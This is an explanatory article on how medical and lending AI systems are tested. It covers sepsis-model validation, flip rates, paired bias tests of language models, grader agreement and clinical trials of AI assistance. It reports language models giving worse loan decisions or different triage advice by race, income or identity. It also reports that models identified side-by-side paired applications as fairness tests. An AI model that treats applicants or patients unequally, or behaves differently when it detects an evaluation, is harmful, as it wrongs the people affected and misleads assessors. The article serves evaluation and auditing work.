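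The new version did better at all four health systems. The old version's AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 across them, even though the model and the definition were the same everywhere, and this is the clearest evidence that place matters. In an earlier study of more than 800,000 visits, the old version did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*.

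Hospitals can't safely copy each other's thresholds. To catch 60% of cases with the new version, Michigan needed a threshold of 14 and Emory Healthcare in Atlanta needed 37. Hospitals also can't work out the predictive value from the base rate alone. At Michigan, 4.1% of the patients in the analysis had sepsis, specificity was 83% and predictive value was 13%. At MetroHealth in Cleveland, only 1.8% had sepsis, but the predictive value was 20% because specificity was 96%. If only the base rate had differed from Michigan's, the predictive value would have been 6%.

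The 60% figure also overstates the model's sensitivity. On Epic's advice, the researchers left out patients who developed sepsis within an hour of arriving and had no blood count yet, because early scores without one are unreliable. These patients made up 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan. If they count as missed, sensitivity there falls from 60% to 42%.

How a study defines one prediction matters even more. Tuttle and colleagues first took one score per hospital stay: the highest in the eight hours before sepsis began or, for patients without sepsis, the highest of the whole stay. This gave the AUC of 0.86. They then checked the model hour by hour to see whether sepsis followed within eight hours. The average AUC fell to 0.62 and the predictive value to 4%, or 24 false alerts for every correct one. A hospital choosing which patients to put on a watch list can use the per-stay figures, but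 a nurse deciding whether to believe an alert needs the hourly ones.

By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using the new version. More than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the old one.

### How many cases are enough

A test at the hospital where a system will be used can still include too few cases. If the system fails on a share *p* of cases, its chance of handling *n* independent cases without failing is (1 − *p*)^*n*. This is 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, so after *n* cases with no failures, an assessor can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. To show at this confidence level that a system fails less than 0.1% of the time, the assessor needs about 3,000 cases if there are no failures, or about 4,700 if there is one.

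The test cases have to be independent of each other and typical of those the system will be used on. Ten scans of one patient provide little more evidence than one scan, and 3,000 scans from one hospital are weak evidence of how the system will perform at another.

The same problem affects sensitivity, because only people with the disease count towards it. If an AI finds 45 of 50 cancers, its measured sensitivity is 90%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 79% to 96%. An assessor who requires 85% can't tell from this result whether the AI meets the requirement. Finding 450 of 500 would narrow the interval to between 87% and 92%. If 1.7% of women have cancer, as in the NHS study, a test would need about 2,900 women to include 50 cancers and about 29,000 to include 500.

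Checking subgroups is much harder. A group that makes up a tenth of those 2,900 women would have about five cancers. Even if the AI found all five, its true sensitivity in that group could be as low as 57%. To measure the group as precisely as the first test measured everyone, the assessor would again need about 29,000 women, or need to recruit more women from that group.

A narrow interval can be misleading when there are very few cases. In the study by Dutta and colleagues, only one patient admitted from the obstetric unit had sepsis. The reported AUC for this group is 0.80, with an interval of 0.78 to 0.81. Under another definition of sepsis, again with one case, it is 0.04, with an interval of 0.03 to 0.05. The researchers calculated the intervals by repeatedly resampling their data, and resampling can't show how much sepsis patients differ when the data include only one.

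Checking many groups also produces false alarms. If an assessor checks 20 groups and each check has a 5% chance of wrongly finding a problem, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. Assessors usually respond by requiring stronger evidence for each finding, which again takes more cases.

### From held-out data to a silent trial

Developers usually test a model first on held-out data, a random share of their cases that they keep out of training. Testing on these cases shows whether the model has merely memorised its training cases, but not whether it will work elsewhere, because the held-out cases come from the same places and have the same quirks.

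External validation tests a system on data from a place or period not used to build it. Bellibatlu and colleagues cite a model for predicting heavy bleeding after childbirth whose AUC fell to 0.60 on 87,662 deliveries elsewhere. Refitting the model to local data raised the AUC to 0.75. A good result at one external site isn't much reassurance. Someone who had tested the old Epic model at only one of the four health systems, the one where it performed best, would have reported an AUC of 0.84.

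Testing a system on data from a later period can reveal drift. Mass General Brigham's hospitals trained the sepsis model on visits from early 2023, and the researchers tested it on visits from March to August 2024. They found no decline in the weekly AUC, but drift can take longer than six months to appear. A separate analysis by the news site STAT found that the predictive value of Epic's algorithm had dropped significantly over time, according to Mayo Clinic Platform's *Early Recognition of Sepsis Looks Much More Doable Now*. Lenders can easily sort their records by date, but the newest loans with known outcomes may already be a year old.

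The assessor can then search for subgroups where the system does badly, including ones that aren't legally protected, such as patients on a particular ward, scans from one machine or borrowers from one broker. For example, Dutta and colleagues found that the AUC for predictions about the next eight hours was 0.90 in the emergency department, 0.82 on the wards and 0.76 in intensive care.

In a stress test, the assessor changes the inputs and counts how many decisions change. They might convert a blood result to different units, delete it or add a small random error. For a credit model, they might recalculate every applicant's debts at a higher interest rate. A stress test can cover events that haven't happened yet, but only those the assessor thinks of.

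The last step before use is a silent trial, in which the system runs on live cases and stores its outputs without anyone acting on them. In one such trial, the NHS researchers found that their threshold was too low. A silent trial also tests the actual data feed, including late and missing results, which a tidy historical dataset may not contain.

A silent trial also prevents the system from influencing its own test results. In the study at four health systems, doctors were already receiving the new version's alerts. An alert could prompt a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, which were part of the definition of sepsis, so a false alarm could be counted as a correct prediction. Wong and colleagues found that sepsis rates stayed close to their earlier levels, which suggests that this effect was small. The Mass General Brigham and Tufts trials avoided this problem because they were silent.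 A lender's silent trial is less informative, because the outcomes of refused applicants are still missing.

### RISED, a set of pass-or-fail tests

Regulators generally ask for evidence of reliability without setting the tests or the numerical limits. Bellibatlu and colleagues try to supply both with RISED, which is named for the five things it measures. RISED uses "sensitivity" to mean how much decisions depend on the threshold, which is not the term's usual meaning.

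| Dimension | Main measurement | Default limit |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Decisions that flip after small changes to the inputs | Under 5% |
| Inclusivity | Gap in AUC between the best- and worst-served groups | At most 0.05 |
| Sensitivity | Decisions that change when the threshold moves from 50% to anywhere between 10% and 90% | At most 10% |
| Equity | Correlation between scores and a separate measure of need | At least 0.70, advisory only |
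| Deployability | Time to score all the test cases | At most half a second |

For the first three, a system passes only if the whole 95% confidence interval is within the limit, and fails only if the whole interval is outside it. Otherwise the verdict is "inconclusive", and saying so is more honest than the usual practice of comparing a single figure with the limit.

The researchers trained models on one synthetic and six real health datasets, and on three datasets about credit and income. The results from five of these ten datasets show the range.

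| Data and outcome | AUC | Reliability | Inclusivity | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic patients, adverse event | 0.96 | 6.4%, fail | 0.06, inconclusive | 20%, fail |
| Diabetes patients, readmission to hospital | 0.64 | 0.04%, pass | 0.26, fail | 49%, fail |
| US health examination survey, diabetes | 0.96 | 2.7%, pass | 0.08, inconclusive | 10%, inconclusive |
| US telephone survey, heart disease | 0.77 | 3.6%, pass | 0.23, fail | 64%, fail |
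| German borrowers, credit risk | 0.66 | 0.9%, pass | 0.06, inconclusive | 89%, fail |

Bellibatlu and colleagues conclude that a model with a good AUC can still have serious faults. Their results support this, since neither of the two models with an AUC of 0.96 passed all the tests. But some of the failures are due more to the tests than to the models. In the telephone survey data, 21% of people had heart disease, so a well-calibrated model would give many people a risk between 10% and 50%. The model fails when the threshold is lowered from 50% to 10% because all of those people are then flagged, but a hospital is unlikely to make that change by accident.

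A useless model can do better, meeting all four binding limits in the table. Suppose a model gives every patient a risk of 5%. Its decisions never flip, its AUC is 0.5 in every group, every threshold between 10% and 90% gives the same decisions, and it answers instantly.

Small groups can inflate the gap in the inclusivity test, as they did in the COMPAS data. In one national survey the gap was 0.33. Without two groups of fewer than 30 people it fell to 0.22, which is still a clear failure. RISED's rules exclude such small groups from the verdict, but the headline figure of 0.33 included them.

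The sample size the paper recommends also seems too small. It recommends about 1,500 cases for an 80% chance of detecting a flip rate one percentage point away from the 5% limit. By its own formula for the margin of error, a model with a true flip rate of 4% would pass only about half the time with that many cases. An 80% chance of passing would take about 3,000 cases.

The limits are conventions, as the researchers acknowledge. The synthetic model failed on reliability at a limit of 5% but would have passed at 7.5%. Nobody has yet shown that systems that fail RISED cause more trouble in use than systems that pass.

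The most important weakness is that every test used a random fifth of the dataset that also supplied the training cases, so the results do not show whether a model would work at another hospital or lender. RISED's code is public and takes minutes to run. A hospital could apply it to its own recent records, which would be a better guide to local performance than any verdict in the paper.

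## Do language models decide the same case the same way each time?

Most credit and diagnostic models change a decision only when the inputs change, as in RISED's reliability test. But a language model can approve an application and later refuse an identical one.

The flip rate, the share of cases whose decision changes, can measure either kind of inconsistency. Suppose a model approves a particular application in 90% of runs. The chance that one run approves it and the next refuses is 0.9 × 0.1, or 9%, and the reverse order is equally likely, so two runs disagree 18% of the time. For an approval probability *p*, the chance of disagreement is 2*p*(1 − *p*), which peaks at 50% when *p* is 0.5.

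A lender can't tell from its approval rate whether a model decides the same application the same way each time. A model that approves 900 of 1,000 applications might approve the same 900 on every run, or it might give every applicant a 90% chance of approval on each run. The flip rate, which is the chance that two runs disagree on the same application, would be zero in the first case and 18% in the second.

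If a case has one correct answer and two runs give different answers, at least one of them is wrong, so the model's error rate must be at least half its flip rate. A low flip rate doesn't prove that the model is accurate, because it could give the same wrong answer every time.

### Why the same facts get different answers

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It calculates a probability for each possible next token, and the software usually picks one at random in line with those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature 0, the software always takes the most likely token, which should make the answers repeatable. But Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) point out in *The Audit Decides the Verdict* that this isn't guaranteed. Two of the services they used added randomness that they couldn't control.

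Turning randomness off also doesn't make a model less sensitive to wording. Suppose a model has a 51% chance of approving an applicant when the file says "works part-time" and a 49% chance when it says "has a part-time job". At temperature 0, it always approves the first version and always refuses the second, so the result depends entirely on which phrase the clerk chose. The flip rate between repeated runs falls from about 50% to zero, but the flip rate between the two wordings rises from about 50% to 100%.

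In *When Names Change Verdicts*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) measured several kinds of sensitivity in 11 language models, using invented cases from ten fields, including lending and healthcare. They set the temperature to 0.1 or less.

| What changed | Example | Average flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | "James Smith" becomes "Jamal Washington" | 2.2% |
| Prestige of a source | A Harvard study becomes a community college study | 5.8% |
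| Framing | 95% of patients survived becomes 5% died | 5.0% |
| Punctuation or one synonym | "Significant" becomes "substantial" | About 5% |

The last row of the table is probably not a fair baseline for the others. Taken literally, it would mean that changing a person's name matters less than changing a comma. Several models had overall flip rates far below 5%, including Claude Opus 4.6 at 1.3%, so a 5% allowance for noise is too high for them. An assessor needs a baseline from the same model and the same cases. The samples were also small, at about 100 pairs of each kind per model. A model with no flips in 100 pairs could still have a true rate of about 3%.

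The highest flip rate, 22.6%, was for investment recommendations when the analyst's credentials changed. Some investors would consider credentials relevant, and any flip rate of this kind depends on somebody's judgment about which details shouldn't matter.

The order in which candidates are listed can also affect a model's decision. When Vohra and Ravikiran asked models to rank four candidates, being listed first raised a candidate by 0.11 places on average, which was at least comparable to any effect of race they found.

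A lender can make its decisions steadier in two ways. It can run the model five times and take the majority decision, which cuts the flip rate from 18% to 1.7% for the applicant with a 90% chance of approval. This reduces only random variation, since a model that consistently reacts to a phrase will do so in all five runs. Alternatively, the lender can use the model to extract facts such as income and debts, then apply fixed rules to them, as a scorecard does. Basu and Chakraborty found that this reduced flips in seven of nine models, in one case from 5.5% to zero. But it raised GPT-5.2's flip rate from 3.7% to 6.2%, probably because the model extracted the facts inconsistently.

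### Mortgage applications that differ only in race

A flip rate doesn't show whether the changed decisions disadvantage one group. If changing the applicant's race flips ten decisions in 100, five might go against each group, or all ten might go against the same one. Paired tests in lending therefore usually report the gap in approvals, which is the number of flips against a group minus the number in its favour.

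In an early example, *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs* (2024), Bowen, Stein and colleagues took 1,000 real US mortgage applications from 2022 and made six versions of each, one for each combination of race (Black or white) and credit score (640, 715 or 790). They sent all 6,000 to OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo at temperature 0 and asked whether to approve the loan and at what interest rate.

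GPT-4 Turbo recommended approval 8.5 percentage points less often for Black applicants than for otherwise identical white applicants. The gap was 13.3 points for applicants with a credit score of about 654. The model also suggested interest rates that were 0.35 percentage points higher on average for Black applicants. To be approved as often as a white applicant, a Black applicant would have needed a credit score about 120 points higher. This figure is often quoted, but the average across eight models was 52 points.

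A real lender would not tell the model an applicant's race, so the researchers also tested indirect signals of race. Replacing the stated race with a distinctively Black or white name shrank the approval gap to 1.3 points. Naming a city with many or few Black residents did not significantly change approvals, though it changed interest rates slightly.

The researchers then added a short instruction to "use no bias" to each question. The approval gap disappeared, and the interest rate gap fell from 0.35 to 0.14 points. An instruction to comply with fair lending laws removed only about 70% of the approval gap and 30% of the rate gap.

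Later evidence suggests that such instructions are unreliable. In *Hidden in the Reasons*, Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026) tested four small open models on 8,373 real applications that lenders had denied. They ran each application twice, changing only the neighbourhood's share of minority residents and, by no more than 10%, its income relative to the surrounding area. Three of the four models denied the minority-neighbourhood version more often. In the worst case, Llama 3.1 denied 54.7% of applications from Hispanic neighbourhoods in New York and 34.0% of the same applications when the details were those of a white neighbourhood.

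Telling Llama 3.1 to ignore the neighbourhood cut its average gap from 12.0 points to 5.6, but telling it to act as a fair lending examiner raised the gap to 14.1. A general instruction to be fair raised another model's gap from 4.1 points to 6.8. The researchers did not use the prompt format each model was trained on, which may have weakened the instructions.

The fourth model, Mistral 7B, denied both versions almost equally often but gave different reasons, which a test of decisions alone would have missed. Among New York applications that it denied in both versions, it listed "Other" as the reason for 51.3% of those from Hispanic neighbourhoods and 7.7% of those from white ones. An applicant can't correct or dispute that reason. Another model listed credit history as a reason more often for minority neighbourhoods, although the prompt contained no credit history.

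These gaps are probably larger than a lender would see in practice. The prompts left out credit scores, so the models had little other information to use. Lenders had also turned down all the applications, and Bowen and colleagues had found larger gaps for riskier loans.

Larger and newer models did better in Vohra and Ravikiran's test. They gave five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, applications that differed only in the person's name. They used 12 invented profiles each for hiring, lending and emergency triage, with 40 names per profile. The models rated applications from 1 to 5, made yes-or-no decisions, or ranked four candidates. None of the 36 planned comparisons between white applicants and another group showed a statistically significant difference after correction for the number of tests. The study would have missed a small penalty in the lending rankings, and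 12 profiles can't represent all borrowers.

Hiring studies also suggest that the direction of bias changes between model generations. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested 14 models on pairs of matched résumés. GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 2023, favoured white-sounding names. GPT-4o mini, from 2024, favoured Black-sounding names, and GPT-5.4 mini, from 2026, favoured neither.

Developers may have partly fixed the problem in their best models, but the two 2026 lending tests also differed in almost everything else. One stated the neighbourhood's racial make-up, while the other only hinted at race through a name, which had a much weaker effect even on GPT-4 Turbo. A lender whose prompts include an address therefore can't rely much on a test of names.

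### Emergency patients with different backgrounds

In 2025 Mahmud Omar and colleagues published a much larger paired test in *Nature Medicine*. They gave nine language models 1,000 emergency department cases, repeating each case with 32 different patient backgrounds but the same clinical details. According to Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025), the models made more than 1.7 million recommendations about how urgent the case was, what tests and treatment the patient needed, and whether to assess the patient's mental health.

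The models sometimes gave different advice depending on the patient's background. They recommended scans such as CT and MRI more often for high-income patients, and advised no further tests more often for low-income patients. Patients described as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+ were more likely to get recommendations for urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessments. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reports that LGBTQIA+ groups got mental health recommendations about six to seven times as often as other groups, and that the patterns appeared in all nine models.

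Some changes of this kind are justified. For example, a doctor might reasonably hesitate to discharge a homeless patient who is still recovering from an infection. Income is harder to defend as a reason for a scan, since it doesn't affect what the scan would find. Clinicians need to decide before the test which details should be irrelevant to which recommendations. Otherwise, two assessors can disagree about how many of the same changes are mistakes.

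In *New Model, Old Risks?*, Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2025) repeated the test on GPT-5, using 500 cases with 32 patient labels and an unlabelled version for comparison. They found no improvement over the older GPT-4o, and worse results on several measures. Names had no significant effect on triage by the five newer models in Vohra and Ravikiran's study, but those models might still fail Omar's test, which stated each patient's background outright.

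Patients also reveal their background in ways that neither test covers. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites evidence that models make racist decisions based on dialect alone. A hospital that lets patients describe their symptoms to a chatbot would need to test for dialect bias separately.

### When the graders disagree

Software can count how often a model changes its approval decision or triage level for the same case. When a model writes an explanation or advises a patient, a person or another model usually has to grade the answer. If graders disagree, the system's result depends on which grader is used.

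Researchers often measure agreement with the intraclass correlation (ICC). It estimates the share of the variation in grades that comes from differences between the answers, rather than from the graders or chance. An ICC of 1 means that the grades differ only because the answers do. At 0.2, about four-fifths of the variation comes from something other than the answers.

Krippendorff's alpha compares the disagreement between graders with the disagreement expected by chance. Suppose two graders each mark 90% of answers as safe. If they did so at random, they would disagree on 18% of the answers (2 × 0.9 × 0.1). If they actually disagree on 9%, alpha is 1 − 9/18, or 0.5, even though they agree on 91% of the answers. An alpha of 0 means their agreement is no better than chance, and a negative alpha means it is worse.

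In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three psychiatrists to grade 360 answers by four language models to invented mental health questions. The psychiatrists had similar training and used the same scoring guide, which covered eight aspects of safety and quality. Their agreement, measured by intraclass correlation (ICC), ranged from 0.087 to 0.295, well below the 0.40 that researchers often treat as the minimum. On one aspect, alpha was −0.203.

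The three psychiatrists disagreed most about suicide and self-harm, where a wrong answer could do the most damage, and least about attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). In interviews, one described putting immediate safety first, another cared more about keeping the person engaged, and the third gave more weight to culture. An answer that firmly directs someone to a crisis line could score well with the first psychiatrist and badly with the second. Three psychiatrists are too few to show how the profession would divide, but a developer might hire about that many experts.

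Adding graders makes the average steadier. *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment* (2025), a study of simulated counselling in Japanese, reported an intraclass correlation (a measure of reliability) of 0.20 for a single expert on one measure and an estimated 0.79 for the average of 15 experts. But if the experts want different things from an answer, a steady average may describe an answer that none of them would choose. Reporting each expert's grades would at least let a hospital see which approach the system follows.

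How much raters agree also depends on the question. In *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026), four raters had an alpha of 0.761 when judging how far a model had recognised a user's delusion, but 0.171 when marking whether it had made a referral. One rater marked a referral in 38% of cases and another in 6%. A yes-or-no question isn't necessarily easier to agree on, especially if the instructions don't define what counts as a yes.

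Language models can grade answers more cheaply, but they have a similar problem. *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (2025) compared four model graders. On empathy and helpfulness, their intraclass correlations (ICCs) were 0.73 to 0.91 for how they ranked systems, but 0.29 to 0.74 for the scores themselves. A hospital choosing between two products might be able to use such grades. But if a regulator required a score of at least 4 out of 5, the same product could pass with one grader and fail with another.

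*Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) proposes that alpha, a measure of agreement corrected for chance, should be at least 0.70 for grading safety and at least 0.80 when the grades decide whether a system goes into use. These limits are conventions. Of the 55 papers on evaluating AI agents that Caban reviewed, 26 can't be compared with them because they reported no measure of agreement corrected for chance.

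Caban also gives an example of a grader that is perfectly consistent but wrong. A program that checks whether an answer contains the word "Paris" will always accept the claim that Paris is not the capital of France. Running a grader repeatedly shows whether it is consistent, but checking whether it is right requires comparison with a trustworthy answer. The psychiatrists' results show how hard such an answer can be to find.

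### When the vendor changes the model

A bank or hospital that buys a tool built on a language model may not know when the model changes. The vendor may rent the model from another company, and the product's name often stays the same.

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* compares the versions of GPT-5 from 15 August and 3 October 2025. On a test of whether the model avoided prohibited answers about mental health, the score improved from 0.273 to 0.926. On extremism, it fell slightly, from 0.933 to 0.925. A hospital that had tested "GPT-5" in August would have had results for a system that behaved very differently seven weeks later.

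An update can change many individual decisions without changing overall accuracy. If the old and new versions each get 10% of cases wrong, they may disagree on as many as 20% of cases. Some applicants would then be refused only because they applied after the update, and a lender that compared only the accuracy figures would not notice. The lender can measure the disagreement by running both versions on the same stored applications and counting the decisions that differ.

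Many providers let customers keep using a dated version for a while, which delays the problem. When the provider retires that version, the lender has to test the replacement before switching.

### A practical test

Suppose a lender wants a language model to recommend decisions on small loans, and an assessor has 500 past applications. A reasonable test would go as follows.

1. Record the model's exact version, the full prompt and all the settings, and run the test through the same software that the lender will use.
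2. Run every application ten times without changing anything. This gives the baseline flip rate.
3. Write several paraphrases of each application and put the facts in different orders. Ask a loan officer to confirm that the meaning is the same, then run them all.
4. Make pairs that differ only in a name, an address or another personal detail that shouldn't matter. Compare the reasons as well as the decisions.
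5. Report each flip rate with a confidence interval, and repeat the test whenever the version or prompt changes.

The assessor should submit the two cases in each pair separately. When Vohra and Ravikiran showed models applications side by side that were identical except for the names, the models ranked them equal every time. In response to an open question about the purpose of the request, the models described it as a test of fairness or bias in 89% of cases. Equal rankings under those conditions are weak evidence of how a model treats real applicants, who arrive one at a time.

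The confidence intervals should be based on the number of applications, not the number of runs. Suppose the decision changes for 20 of the 500 applications when the same application is run twice, and for 30 when a white-sounding name is replaced with a Black-sounding one. The flip rates are 4% (with a 95% interval of 2.6% to 6.1%) and 6% (4.2% to 8.4%). The intervals overlap, so the totals alone are weak evidence that the name affects the decision.

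The direction of the flips can show whether the model favours one group. If 24 of the 30 flips went against the Black-sounding name and 6 went in its favour, the approval gap would be 18 in 500, or 3.6 percentage points. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven only about once in 700 tests. If the flips had split 15 to 15, the model would be just as inconsistent, but the assessor would have no evidence that it favoured either group.

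## Does a good test result hold once people use the system?

The tests described so far compare a system's output with the truth, or with its output on another run. In practice, a doctor or loan officer usually reads that output before deciding, so the result for the patient or borrower depends on both the system and the person using it. A test of the model alone can't detect whether that person trusts bad advice, dismisses good advice, asks a chatbot the wrong question, or slowly loses the skill of working without help.

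Two kinds of study can show whether a good test result holds once people use the system. In a user study, people work through test cases with and without the system, and researchers score their answers. An outcome trial follows real cases and counts outcomes such as cancers that appear later or loans that aren't repaid. User studies are cheaper, and researchers can plant errors that would be unethical in real care. But participants know that a wrong answer in a user study hurts nobody, so they may behave differently at work.

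A model can score much higher on its own than people do when they use it. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reviews a trial by Goh and colleagues in which 50 physicians worked through difficult written cases. Some had only their usual reference sources, and others also had GPT-4. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The physicians may have written poor prompts, stuck to their first guess or dismissed correct suggestions, but the trial didn't test these explanations. GPT-4 is now several generations old, but even a better model would be of little use to doctors who ignore it.

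### When the advice is wrong

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation despite evidence against it. Dratsch and colleagues measured it by giving 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggested ratings that supposedly came from a new AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. According to Sánchez, inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

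The AI was fake and made far more mistakes than a real product would, so these figures don't predict error rates in a clinic. But they show that experience only partly protects against an AI's mistakes. Training may not be enough either. In another trial, 44 physicians had all completed a 20-hour course on AI, and those given deliberately wrong advice from a language model still reasoned less accurately. The trial had no untrained group, so it can't show how much the course helped.

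A missing alert can mislead people too. Ten NHS breast-screening readers looked at 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. For cancers the AI missed, their median sensitivity was 71% without the AI and 39% with it.

Whether this makes the AI harmful overall depends on how often it misses cancers. Suppose its marks raise the share of marked cancers that readers find from 80% to 90%. If it marks 90 of 100 cancers, readers find 9 more of those but miss about 3 of the other 10 that they would have found without the AI, for a net gain of 6. If it marks only 70, they find 7 more but miss almost 10 that they would have found, for a net loss of almost 3. A user study in which the AI errs unusually often can therefore reveal automation bias without showing whether patients would be better off.

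### One tool, two studies in Kenya

Penda Health runs clinics in Nairobi. Most patients there see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a year's internship. Its AI Consult tool uses GPT-4o to check the officer's notes during the visit. A green mark means no concern, and a yellow mark means there are comments the officer can choose to read. A red alert interrupts the officer, who has to acknowledge it but can leave the decision unchanged.

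*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits. Penda randomly gave about half of its officers the tool, and for the others the software recorded alerts without showing them. At first, officers in both groups finished 35% to 40% of visits with a red alert unresolved, so seeing the alerts made little difference. Penda then made the software faster, coached the officers and told each one how they compared with their colleagues. The unresolved share fell to 20% among officers with the tool and stayed at 40% among the rest.

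A panel of 108 physicians rated a sample of the visits without knowing which officers had the tool. In the first month, officers with the tool made 4% fewer treatment errors than the others, which could easily have been chance. In the main period that followed, they made 13% fewer treatment errors and 16% fewer diagnostic errors. The published figures imply that the share of visits with a treatment error was about 49% with the tool and 57% without it. An assessor who tested only GPT-4o could not have predicted the difference between the first month and the later ones.

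The panel saw only the written records, and its members often disagreed. Their chance-corrected agreement on whether a visit contained an error was only 0.22 to 0.29. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, paid for the study and took part in the analysis. Visits with the tool took longer, with a median of 16.4 minutes compared with 13.0 minutes without it.

Patients whose officers had the tool did not clearly do better. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of them were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the other patients, a difference that could be due to chance. Only about four in ten patients answered. Whether patients seek care elsewhere can also be a misleading measure of quality. Those who had received inappropriate medicines were less likely to do so (7.9% against 12.3%), perhaps because they had got the medicine they wanted.

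In a randomised trial at the same network, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues tested whether the tool affected patients' outcomes. They published the results in 2026 as *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. The trial enrolled 9,691 patients, who saw 103 clinical officers. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, as judged by experts. Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it.

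The raw failure rate was slightly higher with the tool, but after adjustment for the clinic and the officer, the odds of failure were 23% lower. The groups were unevenly spread across clinics. At one clinic, 329 patients saw an officer with the tool and only 24 saw one without it. The 95% interval for the adjusted odds ratio runs from 0.55 to 1.08, or from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. Because failure was so rare, chance alone could shift the raw difference by about 6 per 1,000 in either direction, slightly more than the estimated benefit of 5. A large benefit is unlikely given these results, but the trial can't rule out a small one.

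Ignored advice may be part of the reason. Experts reviewed 1,000 outputs that had triggered red alerts and rated 92% of them as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Officers fully followed 19.5%, partly followed 57.3% and ignored 23.2%. The experts considered 72% of these choices unjustified. Unlike Penda's earlier rollout, the trial added no incentives to use the tool, so it came closer to testing what another clinic would get by simply installing it.

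The officers with the tool did write better notes, and experts more often judged their recorded diagnoses and treatment plans appropriate. In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) tested whether better notes meant better care at two clinics in Nigeria. Health workers drafted a plan for each patient and could revise it after feedback from a language model. They changed their prescriptions for more than half of the patients. Academic physicians who read the notes later preferred the revised plans, so an assessment based only on the notes would have favored the tool. But physicians who had examined the same patients saw little or no improvement.

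### Breast screening in Sweden

The MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard screening or to screening in which AI assigned each mammogram to one or two readers and marked suspicious areas. Its main outcome was interval cancers, which appear between screening rounds. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it.

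Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* describes its result as 12% fewer interval cancers with AI (82 against 93). But the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more, so the trial doesn't show a reduction. It was designed to show that the rate with AI was no more than 20% higher, and it did, while radiologists' reading work fell by 44%. That is strong evidence for using the AI as the trial did, but it doesn't cover a service that replaces one of its two readers with AI.

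In the trial, sensitivity for breast cancer rose from 73.8% to 80.5%, with no change in specificity. Much of that rise came from finding about 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women at screening, whereas interval cancers, those diagnosed between screenings, fell by only 0.2 per 1,000. Most of the extra cancers would probably not have caused symptoms before the next screening. Some would have surfaced later and been harder to treat, and others might never have done any harm, but finding either kind raises sensitivity. The trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer or unnecessary diagnoses, so its results can't show how many of the extra cancers were of each kind.

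A software update doesn't necessarily catch the cancers that the old version missed. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* found that the version used in MASAI gave its top score to 45.0% of interval cancers, and a newer version gave its top score to 44.5%.

MASAI's AI was easier to use well than GPT-4 was for the physicians in Goh's trial. It marked a spot on an image, which a radiologist could check by looking, whereas checking a suggested diagnosis can take as much reasoning as reaching one. Sánchez suggests this difference may partly explain why AI has helped more with images than with open-ended diagnosis, but no trial has tested that explanation. MASAI also used the AI to allocate work, so part of the AI's effect didn't depend on whether radiologists followed its suggestions.

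### Skill after the AI is switched off

AI can also mark suspicious growths in live video during a colonoscopy. The usual measure of quality is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer. *Human-machine collaboration in colorectal cancer screening* cites a pooled analysis of 28 randomised trials in which AI raised detection by 20%. *Exploring the influence of endoscopist characteristics and artificial intelligence on adenoma detection*, an observational comparison of 17,604 procedures, reports a smaller gain. Doctors found adenomas in 29.5% of examinations with AI and 27.3% without it, but they did not find more of the advanced adenomas, which matter most.

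Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied how getting used to the AI affects doctors' unaided work. They examined 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres performed without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The adenoma detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, with a 95% interval for the drop of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, HMP Global Learning Network reports. The comparison was not randomised, so other changes could have contributed. For example, doctors may have saved the AI for patients they expected to have adenomas.

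A Norwegian trial found no such loss (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*). The researchers followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI, and counted the examinations in which the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
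|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI helped only the inexperienced doctors. Their rate of finding polyps still looked higher after the AI period than before it, but the difference disappeared once the researchers adjusted for which doctor performed each examination. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp after the AI period were 0.93 times those before it, with an interval of 0.76 to 1.12. The Polish estimate of 0.69 lies outside that interval.

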